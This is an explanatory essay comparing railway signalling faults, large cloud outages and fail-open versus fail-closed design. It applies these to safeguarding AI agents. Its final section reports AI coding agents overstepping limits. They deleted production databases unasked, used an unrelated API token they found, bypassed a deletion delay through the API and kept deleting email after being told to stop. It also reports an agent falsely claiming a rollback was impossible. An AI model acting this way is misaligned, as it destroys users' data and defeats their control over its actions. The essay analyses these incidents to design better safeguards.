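Double switching needs more wire and more relay contacts. The large relays of the early twentieth century had only about twelve contacts, so engineers used double switching selectively. Double switching also makes a single stray wire harder to notice, because the signal keeps working, so a double-switched circuit still needs a wire count. Oehler wanted circuits to reveal this kind of hidden fault.

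### Waterloo, 2017

Leftover wiring has caused another collision since Clapham. At about 5:42 a.m. on 15 August 2017, a passenger train leaving Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph, without injuring anyone. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains that staff working on the signalling had added temporary wires to get around a problem with their test equipment. They did not use the safeguards in the testing standards, and the wires were still there when the line reopened. The wires stopped the interlocking from controlling a set of points, which sent the train the wrong way. RAIB's *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023) lists six incidents in which people misapplied the design or testing rules that followed Clapham. At Dalwhinnie in Scotland, for example, a replacement points machine contained unwanted connections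 for nine months before a train derailed in 2021. An interruption had cut short the final test there too. RAIB fears that the industry will repeat old errors as experienced staff leave.

### Lost restrictions on the Cambrian line

Since 2011, a computer at Machynlleth, called the radio block centre, has sent each train on the Cambrian line its speed limits and permission to travel along a stretch of line, so trains do not rely on signals beside the track. A screen shows the driver the current limit, and equipment on the train enforces it. Signallers enter temporary limits through a separate system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 there were seven temporary limits, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

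Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, a train requested permission to use a section of track already assigned to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as it did ten to twelve times a year when its program could not resolve a situation. It kept its permanent speed limits through the restart but lost the temporary ones, so GEST had to send them again.

This time GEST sent nothing. The signallers' screen still showed green flags for all seven restrictions, indicating that they were in force. The signallers had to check the screen against a printed list before letting trains run again, and the two matched. Normal working resumed at about 11:19.

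The next morning, three trains ran along the coast and their drivers reported no faults. At about 10:02 a fourth approached a level crossing near Barmouth at 80 km/h, although the temporary limit there was 30 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with his display. Drivers are supposed to learn the temporary limits from a weekly notice, but RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) warns that they may trust the screen over their memory of the notice.

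### One stopped thread

The GEST server's program had three relevant threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. One exchanged data with the signallers' screen and another with the radio block centre. The third passed data between them and compared the restrictions held at each end. The first two checked their connections every half-second and would have raised an alarm if either had failed. The third had stopped, and nothing monitored it.

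After the restart, the radio block centre and the screen both treated missing data as a sign that nothing was wrong. The radio block centre received no restrictions, so it operated as though there were none. The middle thread normally updated the screen only when something changed. The screen received no update, so it kept the green flags from before the restart.

A corrupted database record probably stopped the middle thread. GEST stored each restriction in two forms, one measured in kilometres and the other measured from beacons on the track. When a standby server took over, the thread matched the two forms by name. In laboratory tests, a damaged name made the thread stop. When the thread stopped, the server briefly displayed "unknown exception" in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

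The database was sound on 27 September, so any corruption happened in the three weeks before the incident. The thread could have stopped well before the restart without affecting trains, because the radio block centre still had the restrictions in memory. Like the wire at Clapham, the fault became dangerous only after a second event, in this case the restart.

RAIB could not confirm the cause because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service. Evidence was also lost after Clapham, when an engineer worried about safety had the bare end of the old wire cut off and nobody kept it.

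### A check that could not fail

European specifications required the system to manage speed restrictions to safety integrity level 4. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, had built GEST to level 2, which allows dangerous failures a hundred times as often. Ansaldo relied on the signallers' check of the screen to make up the difference, which would have required them to catch 99 of every 100 failed uploads. But both the upload and the screen depended on the middle thread, so when it stopped, the screen would still match the printed list and the check could not reveal the failure.

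Neither specification for GEST stated that the two functions needed separate data paths. Engineers in France wrote the software specification, and a team in Spain wrote the program from it, probably without knowing that the signallers' check depended on this separation. Ansaldo's list of hazards included a requirement that the screen always agree with the radio block centre, but the test for that requirement did not check what happened when part of the software stopped.

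A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. European standards describe a safety case for each reusable product, setting out the conditions under which the product meets its safety target. GEST had no such case. Ansaldo relied instead on its safety work for a French high-speed line that used an earlier form of GEST, and on an analysis of the differences between the two projects.

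The French system was unfinished, and its designers later moved the temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart so that track maintenance staff at another site would not have to check them after every restart. The change also removed the hazard, but nobody made it in Wales, where Ansaldo thought it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, nearly exposed the gap. It asked for evidence that someone had independently assessed the French version, and put the request in its most serious category. Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not required a product safety case, and instead supplied SNCF's review of the whole signalling system. The assessor accepted this and closed the question. Network Rail, which owns the Cambrian line, also reviewed the documents, but RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience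 to examine them rigorously.

### The repair

Immediately after the incident, signallers began entering all restrictions by hand after a restart and checking them with a test train. Later they used a second restart and an independent check of the system's data log. RAIB made five recommendations, covering the supplier's design process, the railway's role in buying safety-critical software, lessons from software failures, the preservation of evidence and a technical repair. Simon French, then RAIB's chief inspector, said that digital railways must detect their own failures and alert the signallers.

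The technical repair took more than four years. Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator, reports that since May 2022 the radio block centre has kept temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer happen. The recommendation on buying software led to a new industry standard, and the one on learning from failures led to a public library of case studies.

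The annex to Stewart's letter describes HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, for comparison. HS1's interlockings hold the speed restrictions themselves, and the signaller's screen gets its information from them after a restart. If an interlocking restarts, it automatically applies all its remote protections, much as British Rail's Solid State Interlocking does after losing its memory.

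### Old passwords and empty lists

Clapham and Waterloo show how maintenance can defeat an interlock that was safe when it was built. If the engineer in the migration example installs a gate but forgets to revoke the agent's old database password, the agent can still bypass the gate, even though every test that sends a command through it will pass.

Another engineer could do the equivalent of a wire count by listing every account that can delete data and comparing the list with the design. A program could repeat the comparison every night. This would find an account that should have been cancelled, but not an extra copy of a password for an account that is supposed to exist.

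Double switching suggests a further protection. The database could refuse to drop a table until a second program, using its own password, had removed a deletion lock. An agent that got around the gate would still face the lock. This works only if the agent can't also get the second password, so the two passwords can't be stored in the same file.

Engineers will sometimes need to bypass the gate, for instance to repair it. The temporary wires at Waterloo stayed in place because removing them depended on someone remembering to do it. A software bypass can instead expire after an hour, and the gate can block a return to normal service while any bypass remains.

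The Cambrian failure came from a different weakness, in how the system recorded what it allowed. After the restart, no train could move until it received a new permission, so losing the permissions was safe. But the temporary speed limits were exceptions to a higher permanent limit, so losing them let trains go faster.

A migration gate could fail in the same way if it keeps its list of protected tables in ordinary memory. A restart empties the list, and the gate may then treat every table as unprotected. Similarly, an agent can lose an instruction not to delete something.

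Saving the list to disk makes the loss less likely, but the file can still become corrupt. The gate should therefore block every drop when the list is missing or unreadable, rather than treat it as a valid empty list. Recording which tables the agent may drop would be safer still, because losing the record would then remove permission. Any screen that engineers use to check the gate should read the rules the gate is applying and show when it last received them. On the Cambrian line, a time beside each green flag could have shown the signallers that the information was older than the restart.

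## When stopping is itself harmful: three cloud outages

When an online service stops, its customers can't use it, and other companies' systems may stop too. By contrast, a train held at a red signal is usually safe, and a migration gate that refuses every table drop does little harm. Three large cloud outages between 2021 and 2025 show how hard it can be to find a safe state for an online service. Ordinary automation caused all three, with no AI agent involved.

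### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a database service called DynamoDB, and many of its other services depend on it. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Software updates DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records as machines fail and AWS adds new ones.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how that software emptied the record for DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines each address should lead to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans from separate zones, so updates continue if one copy fails. Each Enactor could change the live records on its own, whereas British Rail's three processors compared their results before a signal changed.

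An Enactor checked only once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the addresses one at a time, retrying any that another Enactor was updating. On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor was unusually slow. With made-up plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, the one in use. It is, so A begins, and then falls behind.
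2. The Planner keeps writing new plans and reaches plan 140.
3. Enactor B quickly applies plan 140 to every address, then starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100, and the address no longer leads to any machine.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. An empty record could not work at all, whereas the old plan might have worked tolerably for a while, since it presumably still listed some working machines.

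| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The record empties and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the fault to DNS |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the programs that manage physical servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers again, but many requests still fail |
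| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last affected services recover, apart from some data-warehouse clusters |

DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but the event lasted more than fourteen. Much of the delay came from leases, the expiring permissions that a migration gate might use for its table locks. AWS's management programs hold a lease on each physical server and need DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. The leases ran out while DynamoDB was down. Customers' virtual servers kept running, but a physical server without a lease could not accept new virtual servers.

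When DynamoDB returned, the management programs tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. A single lease could expire safely, but the region became much harder to restart because nearly all of them had expired together. A company running hundreds of migration gates would need to spread out the gates' renewals for the same reason.

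AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them on again. It also began building a test of how the lease system recovers, and planned to limit incoming work based on queue length.

### The gap between a check and an action

The Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor changed the record. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it can occur whenever a program tests a condition and acts on it later. Shortening the gap makes failures rarer but doesn't remove the flaw. The Enactors normally finished quickly, which is probably why nobody had noticed the problem.

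A program can keep a condition from changing between the check and the action by holding a lock until the action ends, as a railway interlocking does with a route. But if the program stalls, it may keep the lock and block other programs. Alternatively, it can send the condition with the change. The slow Enactor could have sent the DNS service a request to install plan 100 only if the current plan's number was below 100. If the service had tested the number and made the change in one indivisible step, it would have found plan 140 and rejected the request.

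AWS already made each change as a transaction, so two competing Enactors could not leave an address with a mixture of plans, but the age check ran outside that transaction. The clean-up had a related weakness because it selected plans for deletion by age, when it should have checked whether any address was using them. That check would also have to run at the moment of deletion.

In the database migration, the gate could have the database count every change to the old table. Suppose the count is 5,012 when the comparison starts. The gate would drop the table only if the count is still 5,012, checking the count and dropping the table in a single transaction. If a customer changes her address after the comparison starts, the count rises and the drop fails. The gate would need a similar count for the new table. Customers could keep using the tables during the comparison, but on a busy site the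 count might never stay unchanged long enough for a drop to succeed.

### Google, June 2025

Nearly every request to Google's cloud passes through Service Control, which checks whether the sender is authorized and within its usage quota. Ventrata, a company whose online checkout failed on the day of the outage, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

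On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It rolled out the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields was inserted into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control tried to read a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The gradual rollout gave no protection because the policy that triggered the fault reached every region at once.

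Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new check had an off switch, which they finished rolling out within forty minutes, and most regions began to recover. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. The Iowa region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover. Google's public status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

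Google (2025) attributed the outage to an invalid automated quota update. The update made the quota check, which normally stops a few customers from using too much, reject huge numbers of legitimate requests. Google reported that rented machines already running were unaffected. It promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it can keep serving requests when one check breaks.

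Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting*, a guide for companies that use the same component, explains that a service that admits every request while its quota system is down will rarely admit one it should have refused, because most customers stay below their limits. Google deliberately makes the quota system return a limited number of errors so that nobody builds a service that can't run without it.

Let *q* be the share of requests that a working checker would refuse, *H* the harm from admitting one of them, and *C* the harm from refusing a good request. While the checker is down, the average harm per request is *qH* if the system fails open and (1 − *q*)*C* if it fails closed. If one request in a hundred is bad, failing open is less harmful unless admitting a bad request does more than 99 times as much harm as refusing a good one. A request slightly over quota probably does far less harm than that,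 but a bad table drop can do far more.

The share *q* may also rise when the checker is down. *Reliability security and AI risk notes from infosec textbook* describes an electronic door lock that opens in a power cut so that people can get out. A burglar can get in by cutting the power. An agent could disable a gate by accident if it gets stuck in a loop and sends requests until the gate crashes. If the gate fails open, it will then admit whatever the same faulty agent sends next.

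Failing open is also more dangerous for some of Service Control's checks than for others. Google Cloud's *Admission Control* lists checks of identity, permission to use a resource, billing status and reports of abuse. If the permission check failed open, strangers could read private files. Google has promised to separate Service Control's parts, which would allow quota checks to fail open while permission checks fail closed, but the incident report doesn't specify which checks will do which. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* guide allows services that can't reach Service Control to fail open or closed.

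A company could make the same distinction for its agents. An agent can probably continue if the counter that limits its hourly queries breaks, but a broken check on irreversible actions should still block them. The Coder Cafe's *Fail open fail closed* describes a service of this second kind, whose approval is required to reboot any machine. It rejects a request when it can't reach a system it needs for the decision.

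### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's outage began on 4 October 2021, when a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected the company's whole backbone, the fibre network that links its data centres. The command was meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity. Facebook had an audit tool for blocking such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this one, according to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021). The company later declined to tell Communications of the ACM any more about the tool, so outsiders don't know whether it failed to detect the danger or detected it but failed to block the command.

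A precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites contain the DNS servers that other computers use to find it. Each site announces its servers' addresses to other networks, and withdraws the announcement if it loses contact with the data centres. This helps when one site has a bad connection, because users go to a healthy site instead. With the backbone gone, every site lost contact and withdrew its announcement, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they still worked.

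Facebook's apps could not have worked without the data centres anyway, but the withdrawal also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers needed to diagnose the fault. Their usual remote access had failed with the backbone, and so had the separate emergency network. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures delayed them further. *Facebook outage analysis*, by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, puts the outage at more than seven hours.

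Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and turning everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the caches, which store copies of frequently used data. The engineers restored the load gradually, using experience from drills in which Facebook deliberately takes a data centre or a region offline, though they had never rehearsed losing the backbone.

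If every track relay on a railway drops, every train stops and the railway is still safe. At Facebook, however, each site's safe state depended on another site staying in service. The AWS outage involved the same problem on a smaller scale. Health checks failed on working equipment, software removed that equipment from service, and some customers lost connections because too little capacity remained. AWS's engineers ended the errors by switching off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and the company is now adding a limit on how much capacity the checks can remove. A similar limit at Facebook could have kept some DNS servers announced even when their health checks failed. When every unit appears to fail at once, the most likely cause is a fault in something they share or in the check itself.

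Engineers also need a way to repair a system without relying on the part that has failed. After two global outages of its own in late 2025, the internet company Cloudflare created backup access to 18 key services. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that more than 200 employees practised using the backups in April 2026. In the migration, the engineer's emergency access to the database should likewise work when the gate is down.

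### Choosing a safe state

Sometimes shutting down is still the right choice. In July 2026 the cooling failed at a data centre in the Netherlands and one hall reached 44°C. Google Cloud shut down the remaining machines it could reach, partly to protect customers' data from the heat. Customers lost service for hours, but they could have lost data permanently if the heat had damaged the storage. The right safe state depends on what could be lost under each option and whether it could be recovered.

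Holding the last good state is often the best option when new instructions are missing or make no sense. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that a service that receives implausible settings keep running on the old ones, raise an alarm and wait for a person to approve the change. Cloudflare, which calls this failing stale, now tries the last good settings first and chooses between failing open and failing closed only if it has none. If Service Control had rejected the policy with blank fields and kept the previous one, Google would not have had to choose between refusing all requests and skipping quota checks.

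Saved settings become less reliable as they age, particularly permissions. Google warns that policy changes take about 60 seconds to reach Service Control's permission check even in normal operation. If an engineer withdraws an agent's right to delete files, the agent may still be able to delete a file half a minute later. A gate that kept using its last good permissions through a five-hour fault would extend that delay to five hours. The gate would be safer if it kept restrictions indefinitely but let permissions expire.

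A service can also become read-only, so that users can view data but not change it. This is useful when two copies of the data might otherwise become inconsistent, or when the service has no reliable record of which changes it has already made. A shop's customers could still look up their orders, but they couldn't place new ones. Some might never try again, so a shop would be more reluctant to use this option than a library would be for its catalogue.

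Finishing the current step is best when leaving it half done would be worse than completing it or never starting it. During the AWS outage, Redshift, the company's data-warehouse service, responded to expired credentials by starting to replace the machines involved. It could not get new machines, so some clusters stayed half modified and refused all queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the DNS repair. Permission that lasts through such a step is not enough to finish it if the step also needs new machines and none are available.

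Rollback suits changes that software can still undo exactly, and it needs practice. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because the rollback procedures, which engineers had never tested, were flawed. Rollback is harder for agents because an agent may have changed several systems.

### The half-finished migration

The database migration needs different fallbacks at different points in the night. The table applies if the billing program only reads customer records and the fault lasts until the engineer wakes.

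| When the fault occurs | Safe state | Cost by morning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is copying rows | Hold: the website and billing stay on the old table | The migration is late |
| The website uses the new table, billing the old one | Hold the website where it is and pause billing | Invoices go out late |
| Both programs use the new table, and the old one still exists | Hold, and refuse the drop | Disk space, and staff can't see the phone numbers |
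| The drop has started but not committed | Let the database finish or roll back the transaction | A short wait |

The second row is the hardest. Suppose the agent moves the website to the new table at 2 a.m. and then crashes, and twenty people sign up every hour. By 7 a.m. the new table contains a hundred customers that billing can't see. Making both tables read-only would keep their contents from diverging, but it would also prevent those hundred people from signing up. If the website keeps accepting signups, their records are safe in the new table, and billing can catch up once somebody completes the move.

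Billing has to pause, though, or its 3:15 run will send invoices to old addresses. If billing also records payments in the old table, each table will soon have changes the other lacks, and somebody will have to merge them. Read-only mode then becomes more attractive, especially if the engineer can't stop payments from arriving.

Switching billing to the new table would finish the move quickly, but nobody has yet shown that the new table is complete. Rolling the website back to the old table would hide the latest customers unless somebody copied them across first. The engineer could avoid this by having the website write to both tables during the migration, but that would require more code and add another way for the tables to become inconsistent.

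The engineer has to make these choices before going home, because an agent that may itself have failed can't safely make them at 2 a.m. A small separate program could pause billing over a connection that doesn't pass through the gate. Before the agent switches the website, the gate should check that this program is running and can reach billing.

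## Agents that deleted live data: PocketOS and similar incidents

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

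PocketOS rented its servers from a hosting company named Railway, which has no connection with trains. Crane was using the code editor Cursor, whose agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system where mistakes should not matter. Crane describes these steps:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, presumably a password or key that some part of staging would not accept.
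2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single command containing the token and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

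This took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes.

Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard. The agent deleted the volume through the API, the interface for programs, where deletions took effect immediately. Its command therefore bypassed the safeguard, much as the stray wire at Clapham let current bypass the relay.

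### Where the accounts differ

Four days after the deletion, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API carried out the request immediately. Only Crane reports the nine seconds, the credential mismatch and the unrelated file. Neither account explains how an agent working in staging came to pick a production volume.

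Cursor and Anthropic, the companies that made the agent, have added no information. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from either. Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a live system. Without Cursor's logs, outsiders can't tell whether those guardrails were on or whether they apply to a web request sent to another company.

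Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Railway's Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. A token for staging alone would presumably have stopped this deletion. But Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token screen didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave a token too much access. The narrower tokens also limit where the holder can act more than what the holder can do, and Crane needed a token that could only change web addresses.

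Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane cites a warning in Railway's own documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab answers that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster recovery copies at another site for every customer. They may both be right if they are referring to different copies. Either way, the newest backup Crane could find at the time was three months old.

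The agent used what Railway calls a legacy endpoint. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume, apparently in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. So Railway knew about the difference and had documented it. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Leib that the improvements Railway was discussing with Crane had been in development before the incident.

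### Recovery and repair

Several reports, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describe a 30-hour outage. The figure appears to come from Crane's post, which he wrote 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had restored the three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. That Saturday morning, people had arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

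By Monday 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so nearly all the delay came before the restoration began. The complete outage was shorter than 30 hours, but customers went without their recent records for two days or more.

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a volume deletion requested through the API, as it already did for deletions from the dashboard, and it delays deleting the backups too. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that a runaway script or agent can no longer wipe out data with a single request. The company also promised to make its token screen clearer. Abdelwahab writes that the issue can't happen again, which seems fair for the instant loss of a volume, but an account-wide token in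 a forgotten file still gives whoever finds it full access to the account.

Cooper first responded on X that the deletion should have been impossible and that Railway had "evals for this", meaning tests of how a model behaves. Abdelwahab describes a set of evals for Railway's own agent, which also holds destructive changes for a person to review. The agent at PocketOS was Cursor's, and it sent its command straight to the API, so neither the evals nor the review step applied.

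### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not read Railway's documentation, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane took this as an admission "on the record, in writing".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes text that fits the conversation so far. When Crane asked his question, the conversation contained the command, the rules and a request to explain a disaster. An apologetic list of broken rules fits that conversation well, whatever had produced the command. The model could consult the record of its own actions, so it may well have been right that it never opened the documentation. It had no such record of the computation that led to a deletion instead of some other fix, so "I guessed" is a reconstruction.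 The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also urged caution, because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

The reply also stretches one of the rules it quotes, which forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover what the agent did, though the instruction not to guess presumably did.

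Logs are better evidence. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the data on a user's Mac. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the command from the log. The command lists three folders to delete, followed by "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. This shows exactly what the mistake was, but not why the model made it.

After people reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, investigated a handful of the reports. The team found, as quoted in Willison (2026), that the user had most often given the agent full access without a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a program can reach. The model then tried to change the setting that holds the home directory's location to point to a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. Two Tom's Hardware articles, *Claude nukes a developer's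 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* and *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, report similar losses with another company's models.

An investigator could rerun the PocketOS task a few hundred times from the point of the credential mismatch, varying whether the agent could reach the token and how the rules were worded. If the agent deleted a volume in half the runs regardless of the wording, we would learn far more from that result than from the agent's apology.

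### Five other losses

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says Replit had no way to enforce them. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the live app shared a database with the test version. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data, which is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own accident. Replit then separated the databases, and according to its documentation the agent's sessions now connect to the development one. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to restore the live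 database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on the Core plan.

At DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, an agent deleted the production system because it was working from the wrong list of equipment. Fortune (2026), which reported the loss in March, traces it to a setup mistake on a new laptop. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, describes what happened. Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud equipment and keeps a file listing everything it manages. That file was still on his old computer, so on 26 February Terraform had no record of the existing equipment and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over his old files, and the agent unpacked them and replaced the new list with the old one. The agent then said that a Terraform "destroy" command would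 be cleaner and simpler, which sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the production network, servers and database, including two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

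The OpenClaw case of February 2026 may have involved a lost instruction. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting her mail in bulk and kept going after she told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., so she had to run to the computer and kill the program. Yue says her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room, and that this removed her instruction, much as a restart removed the speed restrictions on the Cambrian line. That is plausible, but nobody has published the condensed text. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as not having figured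 out whether some leftover instruction to be proactive also played a part. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, because those messages were new.

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the story rests on one person's account and the press reports of it. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) summarises Fadilpašić's report, *'I broke something'* (2026). The developer had told the agent to test its repairs on a copy and leave the originals alone, but the copy contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed these links and deleted about 55,550 files, only 7,300 of which it was meant to delete.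 *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a script the agent had written, which failed to recognise this kind of link. The clean-up also destroyed the file versions stored in the project's git history, which might otherwise have served as a backup.

It isn't certain that an agent caused the last of these losses. In October 2026 the makers of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television competition, lost the finished edit of a whole season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources say that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the edit. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both could be true if a person gave an agent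 access it should not have had, but TV4's finding doesn't say so. Because the backup system had failed, the editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage, which survived.

### What was missing

Five conditions could have prevented these losses or made them easy to reverse. Scoped authority means the agent's credentials reach only what its task needs. Proof of target means something other than the agent checks what a command will affect. An independent backup is a copy that the same command can't destroy. Delay leaves time to cancel a deletion. Outside approval requires someone other than the agent to approve the command.

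| Incident | Scoped authority | Proof of target | Independent backup | Delay | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Absent | Absent | Held by Railway, unknown to Crane | Absent | Absent |
| Replit | Absent | Absent | Rollback worked, independence unclear | Absent | Absent |
| DataTalks.Club | Absent | Absent | Held by AWS, invisible to Grigorev | Absent | Grigorev let it run without seeing the real target |
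| OpenClaw inbox | Absent | Right inbox, unapproved emails | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
| 48,000 files | Absent | Absent | Apparently absent | Apparently absent | Unknown |
| Television edit | Absent, if an agent did it | Unknown | Absent, backup failed | Unknown | Unknown |

Scoped authority was missing in every incident in the table. It is also the easiest safeguard to add, since whoever creates a credential can usually narrow it in a minute or two if the service offers a narrow one. Yue's agent only needed to make suggestions. With read-only access, it could not have changed her mail even after losing the instruction.

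In at least four of the cases, someone had written an instruction that should have prevented the damage, and each instruction failed differently. At PocketOS, the rule about destructive commands mentioned only git. Lemkin clearly and repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, but it made them anyway. Yue's instruction may have dropped out of the agent's context. The developer with the 614 pointers had told the agent to leave the originals alone. The agent may have been trying to comply, but it was wrong about what its command would reach, so better obedience would not have saved those files.

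The DataTalks.Club case shows how approval can fail in the same way. Grigorev read the agent's proposal and agreed to it, but the proposal mentioned only the duplicates, and the command ran in a mode that skips Terraform's confirmation prompt. An approval screen that listed the course database and its snapshots by name would probably have stopped him. The list would have to come from Terraform or AWS, because the agent's description misled him.

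A gate could supply proof of target by letting an agent delete only what the gate recorded it creating during the same job. This rule would have blocked the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. It would also have blocked the deletion that followed the pointers, if the gate traced each link to the real file. But the rule would still let an agent delete data that other people may have put into something it created. It would also block an agent from dropping the old table at the end of a database migration, because that table existed before the agent started. Deletions like that need the stricter comparison.

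The recoveries depended largely on luck. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the hosting provider had a copy that the customer didn't know about and couldn't restore without help. Grigorev paid for a more expensive support plan at midnight to get a quick answer. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program restores the latest one to a new database and queries it. If a backup is unusable, he finds out the next morning instead of during an emergency. This nightly test is the kind of regular exercise that Oehler wanted for relays.

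### A route underneath the database

The PocketOS incident also shows a gap in the migration gate, which controls only the command to drop a table. When a volume is deleted, the hosting company removes the database's disk without going through PostgreSQL, so the gate's locks have no effect and there is no transaction to roll back.

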